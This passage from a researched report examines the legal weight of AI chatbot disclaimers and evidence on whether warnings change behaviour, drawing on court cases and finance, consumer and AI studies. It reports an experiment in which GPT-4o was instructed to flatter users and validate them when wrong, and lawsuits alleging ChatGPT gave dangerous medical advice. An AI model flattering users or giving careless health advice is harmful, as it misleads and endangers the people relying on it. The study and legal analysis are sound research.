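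For British consumers, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 has replaced the reasonableness test with a broadly similar fairness test. Under both Acts, a business cannot use a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A patient injured by following an assistant's negligent advice to stay at home would therefore be in a stronger position than the woman with the deposit.

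American states differ on whether to enforce clauses that waive negligence claims. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a patient had to sign one before a charitable hospital would admit him. California's highest court refused to enforce it, because the hospital provided an essential public service and its patients could not bargain. But California courts have enforced similar clauses that people signed to join gyms. A chatbot that people use for both questions about heart medication and holiday plans falls somewhere between these cases. How courts treat it matters for OpenAI, a California company whose terms cap its liability to American users.

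### Misleading a customer

After a grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about the airline's reduced bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, travellers could apply for one within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt spent C$1,630.36 on two flights and later learned that the airline did not accept applications after the trip. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare.

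The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which comes from *Hedley Byrne*. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that relying on the statement was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule, but this did not excuse the airline, because the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

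The Air Canada decision suggests that telling customers to verify what a chatbot says about the company's own business gives the company little legal protection. But the tribunal did not test a disclaimer, because Air Canada relied on the terms of its contract without producing them. Blanchard and colleagues cite the case when they write that the protection companies get from disclosure "appears limited". That may be right, but it goes further than the decision. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

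A German appeal court reached a similar result in May 2026, in a case about a beauty clinic run by two doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. Someone asked the clinic's chatbot whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said yes and offered an appointment, though neither had trained as a specialist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued to stop the claims. According to the judgment, which the association has published, the clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that the public knows AI makes mistakes, and that patients would look at the doctors' correct profiles anyway.

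The court in Hamm ruled for the association on every claim. It treated the chatbot as a tool under the clinic's control, noting that the clinic had easily stopped the false answers with an instruction and a keyword filter. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the two cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. As of June 2026, the Hamm judgment was not final, and the clinic could appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

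Both companies could have checked the answers against their own records. There is no such record to check when an assistant advises a stranger about her health or savings, so a user suing OpenAI would need a better argument than the one that worked for Moffatt.

### Fine print and the overall impression

US law on deceptive marketing gives disclaimers less weight. An advertisement is judged by the overall impression it gives, and true statements in the small print do not make up for a false impression. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), companies had mailed cheques, usually for $3.50, that looked like refunds. They disclosed in small print on the back that anyone who cashed one was signing up for internet access at $19.95 or more a month. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 225,000 people and businesses billed ever logged on. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the mailing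 was deceptive even though it disclosed the terms.

By the same reasoning, a footer that says "not legal advice" would not protect an app called "Ask a Lawyer" that promises expert help with your case. A prominent disclaimer would be more likely to protect it. However, individuals cannot sue under the federal law the FTC enforces, so they have to hope the agency acts, as it did against DoNotPay, or use their state's consumer law.

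### Clauses in investment advisers' contracts

A disclaimer can itself create legal risk for an investment adviser. Some advisers' contracts contain a "hedge clause" that appears to limit the adviser's liability to, for example, gross negligence. The Investment Advisers Act makes any such waiver void, but the SEC worries that clients will believe the clause and not sue. In its 2019 interpretation of advisers' duty, the SEC said there are "few (if any)" circumstances in which an adviser may give retail clients a contract clause that claims to remove rights they cannot waive.

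In January 2022 the SEC fined the investment adviser Comprehensive Capital Management $50,000 for a liability clause that could lead clients to give up valid claims. The SEC's position covers only investment advisers, but a chatbot's terms raise the same worry. A user who reads that OpenAI's liability is capped at $100 may give up on a claim that local law would allow, and few users will know what "to the extent permitted by law" means for them.

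### Defamation

The clearest legal success for an AI company's warnings came in a defamation case. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

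The judge gave three independent reasons. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, and Riehl admitted that he had not believed it. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that this admission and ChatGPT's warnings about inaccurate information counted against Walters. Second, Walters failed to prove that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he could not recover damages. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, had argued that the company was not even negligent, partly because it makes great efforts to warn users about invented facts.

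The first reason does not apply when a user follows bad advice. Walters's reputation could suffer only if readers believed the allegation, so a warning that made Riehl doubt it protected Walters too. In an advice case, the person harmed is the reader, who must have believed the advice and acted on it to have a loss to claim. The warning can therefore show only that she perhaps should have doubted the answer.

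That could still help the provider. A claim for misrepresentation requires reasonable reliance, and a court may reduce compensation if the user was partly at fault. The provider has a stronger argument if the assistant invented a statute, which the user could have looked up, than if it failed to ask about her medication. The finding on negligence is easier to apply here, since warnings can be evidence of care in both kinds of case. But a court could decide that a careful company would also have made the assistant ask more questions.

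A regional court in Munich was less willing to expect readers to doubt AI. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown above search results, had falsely linked two publishing companies to scams. One overview began "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports Google's argument that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the overview made sense on its own and gave no sign of being unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. On 28 May 2026 it ordered Google not to repeat most of the false claims.

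The overview carried no warning, so the court did not decide whether a prominent one would have helped Google. But it said the feature would lose much of its usefulness if people generally considered it unreliable, so a warning might not have changed the outcome. The order is preliminary, and Google stressed that it was not final in a statement to The Decoder, reported in *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

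In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the Munich ruling alongside decisions from Hamm, Hamburg and Frankfurt, and concludes that any company that offers a generative system to the public now "owns what that system says". German law may be heading that way, but none of these cases concerned someone seeking compensation after following an AI's advice.

### Mushrooms, horseradish and defective products

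People injured by a defective product often don't have to prove that its maker was careless. This rule would help AI users, who can rarely find out how a company trained or tested its model. But courts have been reluctant to extend it to information.

In 1988 two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms, ate them and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product, even though the printed book is one, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The readers argued that the publisher should at least have warned them that it had not investigated the contents. The court thought this unnecessary because publishers do not guarantee what their authors write, so the publisher avoided liability without any disclaimer.

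Chatbot providers cannot simply rely on this ruling. The court distinguished books from navigation charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. It added that software might also be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

In *Krone* (2021), the EU's highest court ruled that wrong health advice does not make a newspaper a defective product, because the advice is a service unrelated to the printed newspaper. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours to treat rheumatic pain, when it should have said minutes. A reader who left it on her ankle for about three hours had a toxic skin reaction and claimed €4,400. National law could still let her claim on other grounds, such as negligence.

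American judges have started to apply this distinction to chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue claims against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. The company settled, so no trial tested this approach. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have also refused to let chatbot companies use Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what other people post.

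Two suits against OpenAI in California concern medical advice. In one, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering their daughter off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In the other, a man says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of arteries in the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The courts have yet to decide either case. If the suits go ahead as product claims, OpenAI's liability clause will probably not help it much, since American courts generally do not let sellers disclaim liability for injuries from defective products. It will matter more whether the courts treat a dangerous tapering schedule as a design defect or as expression.

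### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly includes software and AI systems, whether they run on the user's device or online, and whether or not the user pays. A company cannot exclude or limit its liability to an injured person by contract, so a $100 cap would have no effect on these claims.

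The directive's preamble states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A court must consider how a company presents its product, so "not for diagnosis" may still have some influence. But the court must also consider foreseeable use, and a company can expect people to ask a chatbot about their symptoms. A disclaimer could matter more if the user was at fault, because a court may then reduce or refuse compensation. A specific warning beside the answer, such as "do not stop this medicine suddenly", would support that defence much better than "ChatGPT can make mistakes".

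The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. A claimant with a plausible case can get a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

But a claimant first has to show that a bad answer is a defect in software. The preamble says that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. A provider would cite this passage and *Krone* to argue that its software worked even though the text it produced was wrong. A claimant would reply that an e-book exists before anyone opens it, whereas an assistant runs software to compose an answer for one person. The preamble also says that a manufacturer remains liable when it designs a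 product that can develop unexpected, harmful behaviour.

The claimant's argument seems strongest when the harm comes from how the assistant handled the conversation. "Rest and take small sips of water" would be harmless in a magazine, but it is dangerous advice for someone with diabetes who has skipped insulin. If the assistant gives it without asking about illnesses or medication, the failure to ask looks like a fault in the software. A false statement about how long to leave horseradish on the skin is much closer to *Krone*, because it would mislead any reader. The EU's highest court will probably have to decide which errors count as faults in the software.

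Even if claimants won on that point, people with money or legal problems would gain little. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used for work, but not purely financial loss. A patient who cannot work after an injury can claim lost wages because they follow from the injury. A saver who loses €3,300 in an unsuitable fund cannot claim under the directive, nor can a tenant who misses a court deadline. Both would have to rely on national law, including its rules on negligence and contract.

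The start date creates another gap, because a model on the EU market before then stays under the 1985 rules, even if it injures someone in 2027. A later update can bring it under the new rules only if it counts as a "substantial modification", such as a change that creates a new hazard. Providers update their assistants often, so the parties will probably argue over which update brought the product under the new rules.

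The table shows what a disclaimer does to each claim.

| Claim | Effect of a disclaimer | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent advice causing financial loss (UK) | Can defeat the claim, but for consumers only if it is fair | *Hedley Byrne v. Heller*; *Smith v. Eric Bush*; Consumer Rights Act 2015 |
| Negligence causing death or injury (UK) | Cannot exclude liability | Consumer Rights Act 2015 |
| Negligence after signing a release (California) | Fails for a hospital, can work for a gym | *Tunkl v. Regents* |
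| Misleading a customer (Canada, Germany) | Not directly tested, but pointing to correct information elsewhere did not help | *Moffatt v. Air Canada*; Hamm ruling, open to appeal |
| Deceptive marketing (US) | Fine print does not cure a false overall impression | *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* |
| Breach of an investment adviser's fiduciary duty (US) | Cannot waive the duty, and may itself break the law | Investment Advisers Act; SEC interpretation of 2019 |
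| Defamation (US) | Error warnings helped the company | *Walters v. OpenAI* |
| False claims about a company (Germany) | "Users can check" failed, in a case with no visible warning | Munich ruling, preliminary |
| Harmful published information, as a product claim | Rarely needed, because information is not a product | *Winter v. Putnam's*; *Krone* |
| Defective software causing injury (EU) | Cannot exclude or cap liability, but a clear warning may count against a careless user | Directive 2024/2853 |

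## What earlier financial and consumer warnings achieved

When a court holds a warning against a careless user, it assumes that the warning could have changed what the user did. Researchers had tested that assumption for decades before chatbots existed, using advertisements for funds, loans, diet products and cigarettes.

A warning can change a decision only if the person sees it, understands it, believes it applies to them, remembers it when they decide, and acts on it. Wogalter and colleagues (2002) describe a similar sequence of attention, comprehension, beliefs, motivation and behaviour.

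People drop out at every step, so the success rates multiply. If 80% of people get through each of the five steps, only 33% get through all of them. If 95% get through each of four steps but only 20% get through the other, the warning works for 16%. Perfecting the four good steps would raise that to 20%, while doubling the success rate of the weak one would raise it to 33%. Larger type therefore helps little if most readers think the warning is meant for somebody else.

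### Seen and understood

Dutch lenders must include "Caution! Borrowing money costs money" in their advertisements for consumer credit. Within half a year, more than 80% of the Dutch population could recite the slogan, and in 2009 the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, declared it a success. By 2016 the AFM had studied how the warning affected behaviour and found no effect on how often people clicked on loan advertisements, how they browsed, or what they chose when they asked for a quote. The AFM describes both its early verdict and these later findings in *Disclosure* (2019), a joint report with ASIC, and adds that it cannot rule out a long-term benefit.

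The slogan was at least easy to understand. Australian firms that give general advice must warn clients that it ignores their personal circumstances, as Westpac's staff did in their calls. In ASIC's research, only 41% of participants understood the limits of such advice, and 38% believed the adviser was responsible for considering their financial circumstances. Most did not say they would check whether the advice suited them. Some saw the warning as a way for companies to "cover themselves", and others assumed the adviser would mention anything they needed to know. Many people remain mistaken despite the warning, though these figures alone can't show how many would have understood without it.

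Denials seem particularly hard to get across. *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) describes an experiment with 600 doctors and pharmacists about two unrelated drug companies, Schering-Plough and Schering AG. A disclaimer in an advertisement saying the companies were not connected reduced wrong answers from 58% to 46%. But even fewer people thought the companies were related after reading a version that falsely said they were. Many readers apparently took in very little of either sentence. "I am an AI, not a doctor" is also a denial, though a much shorter one.

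### The "past performance" disclaimer

American fund companies tend to advertise the funds that have done best recently, although past returns are a poor guide to future ones. The SEC requires these advertisements to carry a warning, usually worded "past performance does not guarantee future results".

Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, tested the SEC's warning for fund advertisements on more than 500 students at two universities. Each student read an advertisement for an invented fund that had beaten its peers. The advertisement carried no warning, the SEC's warning or a stronger one. The students then rated the fund's prospects and how likely they were to invest.

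The SEC's wording changed neither students' expectations nor their willingness to invest. *Selling the Outlier* (Taha, 2015) reports that the stronger wording reduced both, by 12% to 23% depending on the measure. The stronger warning told readers not to expect the fund's performance to continue, explained that funds which beat their peers generally don't keep doing so, and added, "Strong past performance is often a matter of chance." Real investors would probably respond less. The researchers conceded that students in a study read an advertisement more carefully than someone leafing through a magazine, according to Dow Jones' *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading*.

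The SEC's wording fails because an investor can agree that nothing is guaranteed and still think that a fund with five good years is the best bet for a sixth. *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which investors understood the disclaimer but misapplied it. A stronger warning helped only if it addressed the belief that a winning streak will continue. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" has the same weakness, since a user can accept it and still assume that this particular answer is right.

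A better warning can also be short. In *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*, Newall and Parker had 1,003 Americans choose one of four similar funds. The sensible choice was the cheapest fund, but the funds with the best past returns charged the most. Each participant saw one of four disclaimers.

| Message of the disclaimer | Chose the cheapest fund | Chose the fund with the best past returns |
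|---|---|---|
| Past performance does not guarantee future results | 12.3% | 43.1% |
| Fees are a permanent loss of wealth | 14.7% | 38.0% |
| Fees are the most important factor in performance | 17.9% | 32.7% |
| Some people go by past performance, but low-fee funds do best | 20.7% | 28.4% |

The last message worked best, probably because it describes the common mistake and what to do instead. Even with that message, almost four in five people ended up with a fund that cost more than it had to.

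In *Persistence is futile*, Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton (2021) had 1,600 participants choose between a cheap and an expensive fund 60 times, with feedback they could learn from. The standard disclaimer did not help most of them, and it worsened the choices of those with low financial literacy. A disclaimer about the advantage of low fees reliably helped.

It is less clear who benefits most from a strong warning. ASIC and the AFM cite an American experiment in which a strong warning influenced investors who knew little about finance but not those who knew a lot. The researchers suggested that knowledgeable investors may be too confident in their beliefs to change them.

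### "Results not typical"

Readers may find a warning clear and convincing and still think of themselves as exceptions. Until 2009, American advertisers could show a customer who had lost a lot of weight as long as they said such results were not typical. Taha describes two studies for the FTC that led the agency to end this practice. In one, people saw testimonials with disclaimers such as "Results not typical". Depending on the version, 23% to 51% still believed at least half of new users would do about as well as the people in the advertisement.

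Giving the typical result worked better. The FTC tested an advertisement in which customers claimed to have lost 48 to 72 pounds. Without a disclosure, 39% of readers thought new users could expect to lose at least 40 pounds on average. When the advertisement included the average loss, about 10 pounds in three months, only 10% thought so. But 42% of the readers who saw this disclosure still expected an average loss of at least 20 pounds, twice the stated average.

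Patients make similar exceptions for doctors they trust. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* cites research in which many people accepted that conflicts of interest might influence doctors in general, but few could imagine this of their own doctor. A user who has had a hundred good answers from an assistant might well feel the same way about it.

### Remembered and acted on

Some warnings work by reminding people of what they already know. In experiments that Taha reviews, people saw an advertisement for two successful funds from one company. Those told that these were "2 of 30 funds" discounted the good returns heavily. People who were not told this did not think the company had fewer funds, so they had the relevant knowledge but did not use it without a reminder. The reminder made no significant difference to participants with below-average statistical reasoning, perhaps because they did not see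 why the number mattered.

A reminder helps only as long as people notice it. When a notice appears under every answer, people may respond to it less as it repeats, an effect called habituation. In finance, the evidence for this is mostly indirect. One participant in ASIC's research admitted to glossing over the general-advice warning because "disclaimers are thrown everywhere on everything", and FCA researchers have suggested that "warning fatigue" may explain some failures. The Dutch slogan may never have worked, so its failure is not clear evidence of habituation. American e-cigarette packs carry only one warning, but researchers recommend rotating several, according to UNC Lineberger's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions*.

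Repeating a warning can also mislead people. In two experiments that Green and Armstrong summarise, 146 people read health claims, some of them labelled as false, and later remembered some of the false claims as true. After three days, this mistake was more common when the label had been repeated, because the claim had become familiar and people's memory of the label had faded. Older adults were particularly prone to it.

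Even people who remember a warning may not act on it. Australian lenders must warn customers that small short-term loans are expensive and that there are alternatives. Interviews for ASIC suggested that borrowers largely knew this already. They needed the money quickly and had few other ways to get it. One said, "I'd be on the streets, homeless, if I didn't have this option."

People can also trust information less and still rely on it just as much. CPA Practice Advisor (2018) describes an experiment in which investors read a press release from a drinks company. Those who also saw a disclaimer rated the information less reliable (4.86 out of 7, compared with 5.36), but both groups reduced their valuations of the company by about the same amount. Measuring only trust would have made the disclaimer look effective, although it had no visible effect on reliance.

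### What disclosure does to the adviser

The research so far treats the advice as fixed, but a warning can also change the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed this in an experiment where 147 students acted as advisers or clients and valued jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value. Clients read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, and estimated its value. All clients earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when their client was accurate, while others earned more when the client guessed too high. In one group with this conflict of interest, a note in large bold type disclosed it to the client.

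| Average per jar | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. Clients became more sceptical, but the gap between the suggestion and their own estimate grew by only about $2.50. They made larger errors than clients who knew nothing about the conflict. They also earned less, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

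The jars held $18.16 on average, so the clients in the last column were almost exactly right as a group. This was partly luck, since people tended to underestimate the jars' value and the inflated advice raised their estimates. Individually they were further off, because their estimates varied more. Cain repeated the experiment with 261 people and the sale prices of real houses, which participants could judge better. Each client kept the same adviser for four rounds and learned some of the true prices between them. Clients now discounted conflicted advice significantly, but advisers still exaggerated more when they had to disclose the conflict. They suggested $255,394 on average, compared with $236,137 when it stayed secret.

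There are two likely reasons why advisers do this. One is strategic, in that they expect the client to discount the advice, so they inflate it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, meaning that they feel entitled to mislead the client because they have given a warning. The coin experiment cannot separate the two, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) later studied both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

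An assistant presumably feels no guilt, but a disclaimer could relieve the guilt of the people who decide what it may answer. If a company's terms include "not medical advice", those people might feel freer to let the assistant give confident answers about medicines. This is a guess, because the experiments involved students competing for a few dollars, which is a very different setting. The experiments would apply more directly if assistants started earning referral fees, because disclosing the fee would be the obvious remedy.

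In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that clients who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest could trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests. Chatbots may have an advantage here, since users can ignore their advice without offending anyone.

In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that laboratory results are mixed on whether disclosure backfires, and that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harm. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Real conflicts of interest are usually subtler, and the adviser may sincerely believe the advice.

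### Where warnings work

Warnings about physical danger have a better record. Green and Armstrong oppose compulsory disclaimers, but they report a 1997 meta-analysis of 15 studies in which warnings increased compliance by 15.7% on average. In a third of the comparisons, the warning had no effect or made behaviour less safe. In one field experiment, teenage boys who saw a sign forbidding them to dive into shallow water were more likely to dive than boys who did not.

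Cigarette packs provide some of the best evidence, because researchers have tested warnings on smokers in daily life. Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, put labels on the packs of 2,149 American smokers for four weeks. Of the smokers with pictorial warnings, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with text alone. At the end, 5.7% of the pictorial group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for at least a week. These effects are modest but matter across millions of smokers. Pictures may work partly through emotion, and Noar and colleagues (2020) discuss what this implies for the choice of images.

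Food labels suggest that warnings also work better when they tell people something new. Chile introduced compulsory warnings on unhealthy foods in 2016. INFORMS's *Are Nutritional Warning Labels Effective at Steering Consumers Away from Unhealthful Foods?* (2022) reports that people then bought less of the breakfast cereals with warnings, but the labels had no such effect on chocolate and cookies. Most people already know that chocolate is full of sugar, but they may think a cereal is healthy.

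The successful warnings mostly gave people information they didn't have or weren't thinking about, close to the moment of choice, and left little doubt about what to do. By this standard, an error warning on a chatbot is like a sugar warning on chocolate, since most of the young investors in the FCA's survey already knew that AI can be wrong. A notice that users have no recourse would be more like a sugar warning on cereal, because it is more likely to tell them something new.

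Quitting is good for practically every smoker, so a tobacco warning only has to discourage smoking. Warnings about past returns are similar, because investors should nearly always ignore those returns. But much of what an AI assistant says is correct, and a warning that made people ignore all of it would leave some of them worse off. The aim is appropriate reliance, which requires users to become more suspicious of wrong answers than of right ones. A fixed notice under every answer doesn't help them tell the two apart.

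### The case against compulsory disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known general case against mandatory disclosure in a 2011 article, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, and later in a book. They argue that lawmakers choose disclosure because it looks cheap and offends almost nobody, but that people facing an unfamiliar and complicated decision rarely read what they receive or know how to use it. Each new notice also leaves people less attention for the others. In their view, shorter notices do not solve this, because the decisions remain complicated.

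Many of the results above support them. Taha cites their work showing that people handle numbers badly and that long disclosures overwhelm readers. He suggests that regulators consider banning advertisements of atypical results. Green and Armstrong go further, concluding from a review of 18 experiments that compulsory messages increased confusion in every one. That conclusion is too strong even by their own account, in which the Schering disclaimer reduced the share of wrong answers.

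Their own experiment, run for a court case about a compulsory disclaimer, is also weaker evidence than it seems. Florida dentists who advertised a certain credential in dental implants had to add that the state dental board did not recognise the organisation that awarded it. Of the participants who saw this disclaimer, 21% recommended a rival dentist without the credential, compared with 13% of those who did not see it. With about 100 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

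The most serious reply is that disclosure can work even if most consumers never read it. ASIC and the AFM accept that it often fails to protect individuals, but they point out that regulators use it to keep markets transparent, and that journalists, competitors and intermediaries use it to compare firms. A newspaper, for example, can read the small print on fund fees and rank the funds for everyone else. Consumers can also go back to the documents in a dispute.

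This defence depends on the disclosure containing information that people can compare across products. A journalist can't use "ChatGPT can make mistakes" to rank assistants, since it is equally true of every rival. If a company published how often its assistant misses an emergency, or recommends shares to people who will soon need their money, others could check and use those figures.

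## Experiments on warnings in AI advice

A warning might help the person reading an answer even if it is no use to a journalist comparing assistants. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by adding notices, labels and admissions of uncertainty to AI advice and examining how people judged the advice.

The experiments seem to disagree largely because they measured different things. A warning can make someone trust an answer less, check it against another source, or stop relying on it, and each can happen without the others. For example, the disclaimer on the drinks company's press release lowered trust but had no visible effect on reliance.

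Blanchard and colleagues organised their June 2026 review around this distinction, and they also separate trying to check an answer from succeeding. All 18 studies in their table looked at reliance, but only six looked at checking and two at scepticism. The research therefore rarely shows why a warning fails. Readers may never have become sceptical, may have had doubts but not acted on them, or may have checked the answer and missed the error.

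The review concludes that general warnings have the "weakest and most mixed effects" of the methods it covers, though only three of its 18 studies tested a general warning or disclaimer. In one of the three, discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

### What a useful warning would be worth

Lower reliance is not always an improvement. Suppose an assistant's investment advice is right 90% of the time, and people follow 80% of it whether it is right or wrong. Each person who follows right advice gains £500, and each person who follows wrong advice loses £5,000. Out of 100 people, 72 follow right advice and gain a total of £36,000, while eight follow wrong advice and lose a total of £40,000. The average result is a loss of £40 per person.

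If a warning makes people slightly more cautious about all advice, so that they follow 72% of it instead of 80%, the average loss falls to £36. A warning that halved reliance on wrong advice, from 80% to 40%, without changing reliance on right advice would turn the loss into an average gain of £160. If the drop from 80% to 72% affected only wrong advice, people would break even on average.

General caution helps in this example only because following the assistant loses money on average, so people would do best to ignore it altogether. If the advice were right 98% of the time, a group in which 72% followed it would end up £31 per person worse off than a group in which 80% did. Caution stops helping once accuracy rises above about 91%. To show whether a warning helped, an experiment therefore has to report results for right and wrong advice separately, and most of the experiments below do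 not.

### Labels and trust

The largest experiment is in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Sycophantic AI flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. The final sample was 2,610 people who had been through a personal conflict, such as one about excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Each participant discussed their conflict over eight messages with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

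One group saw no label. A second saw a banner above the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth saw the same warning plus a statement that such validation harms people's relationships and well-being. Participants then rated the chatbot, how right they had been in the conflict, and whether they should apologise or otherwise try to resolve it.

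The table gives the effect of each banner compared with no banner, in standard deviations. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No reliable change | -0.18 | -0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No reliable change | -0.11 | -0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No reliable change | -0.11 | -0.11 |
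| Likelihood of using it again | No reliable change | -0.15 | -0.11 |
| Belief in having been right | -0.05 (-0.15 to 0.06) | -0.08 (-0.19 to 0.03) | -0.09 (-0.20 to 0.02) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | 0.03 (-0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (-0.05 to 0.17) | -0.01 (-0.12 to 0.09) |

Even the effects on trust are small. With the largest, -0.18, there is about a 55% chance that a random person from the group with that label trusts the chatbot less than a random person from the group without a label. If the label had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

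The researchers conclude that explicit labels change how people see the chatbot but do not reliably change its influence on them. The data fit almost as well with the labels having similarly small effects on both. The explicit labels moved people's belief in having been right by an estimated 0.08 or 0.09 in the helpful direction, nearly as much as they moved perceived objectivity, but only the effect on objectivity is statistically significant, and the other just misses. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that would matter, and the intervals for both explicit labels extend past that for this belief, so a small benefit to people's judgement remains possible. The results are less promising for repairing the conflict, at least for the longest label, whose interval ends at 0.09, below that threshold.

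The plain "AI, not human" banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome, presumably because people already knew they were dealing with an AI. This suggests that the words "I am an AI" in the disclaimer "I am an AI, not a doctor" may have little effect, but the experiment did not test the words "not a doctor".

It also has limits as evidence about advice on money, law or health. The researchers told the chatbot to flatter every participant and did not compare it with an honest one, so the results cannot show how much influence a label had to undo. Participants reported their judgements and intentions straight after the chat, but the researchers did not record whether they apologised. A sceptical user also cannot look up the right answer to a quarrel. The closest parallel is someone who has already decided to put his savings into a single share and asks an assistant to approve.

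The labels did not change how understood and cared for people felt, and the researchers suspect that flattery may work through those feelings. They also suggest that people may not see a general warning as relevant to them, just as dieters and investors in older research made exceptions for themselves.

In October 2023, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 German adults a conversation between a user and a chatbot about nanoparticles in sunscreen (*AI talking science*). Some participants also saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and their quality might be poor. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Their existing attitudes to chatbots mattered far more.

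This probably doesn't contradict the larger study. Converted roughly to the same scale, the two non-significant effects are about 0.1, similar to several of the drops in trust that Ibrahim and colleagues detected with more than twice as many people per group. More than half the participants (55%) failed a check on whether they had taken in the notice, although excluding them did not change the result. The information about sunscreen was also correct, so a notice that made people distrust it would have left them worse informed.

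### Naming the source

A label may matter more when it distinguishes the AI from a human expert. In a second experiment, with 1,059 people, Greussing and colleagues attributed the same sunscreen information to either a chatbot or a scientist. Participants rated the scientist 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.11.

People did not show this preference for the expert when asked whether they would act on legal advice. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, showed 100 people in the UK a series of legal problems, each with advice from a lawyer or a language model. In one, a neighbour who had repeatedly failed to get planning permission seemed about to demolish his own house with a rented digger and pretend it was an accident. Participants rated how willing they would be to act on the advice, and half of them knew who had written it.

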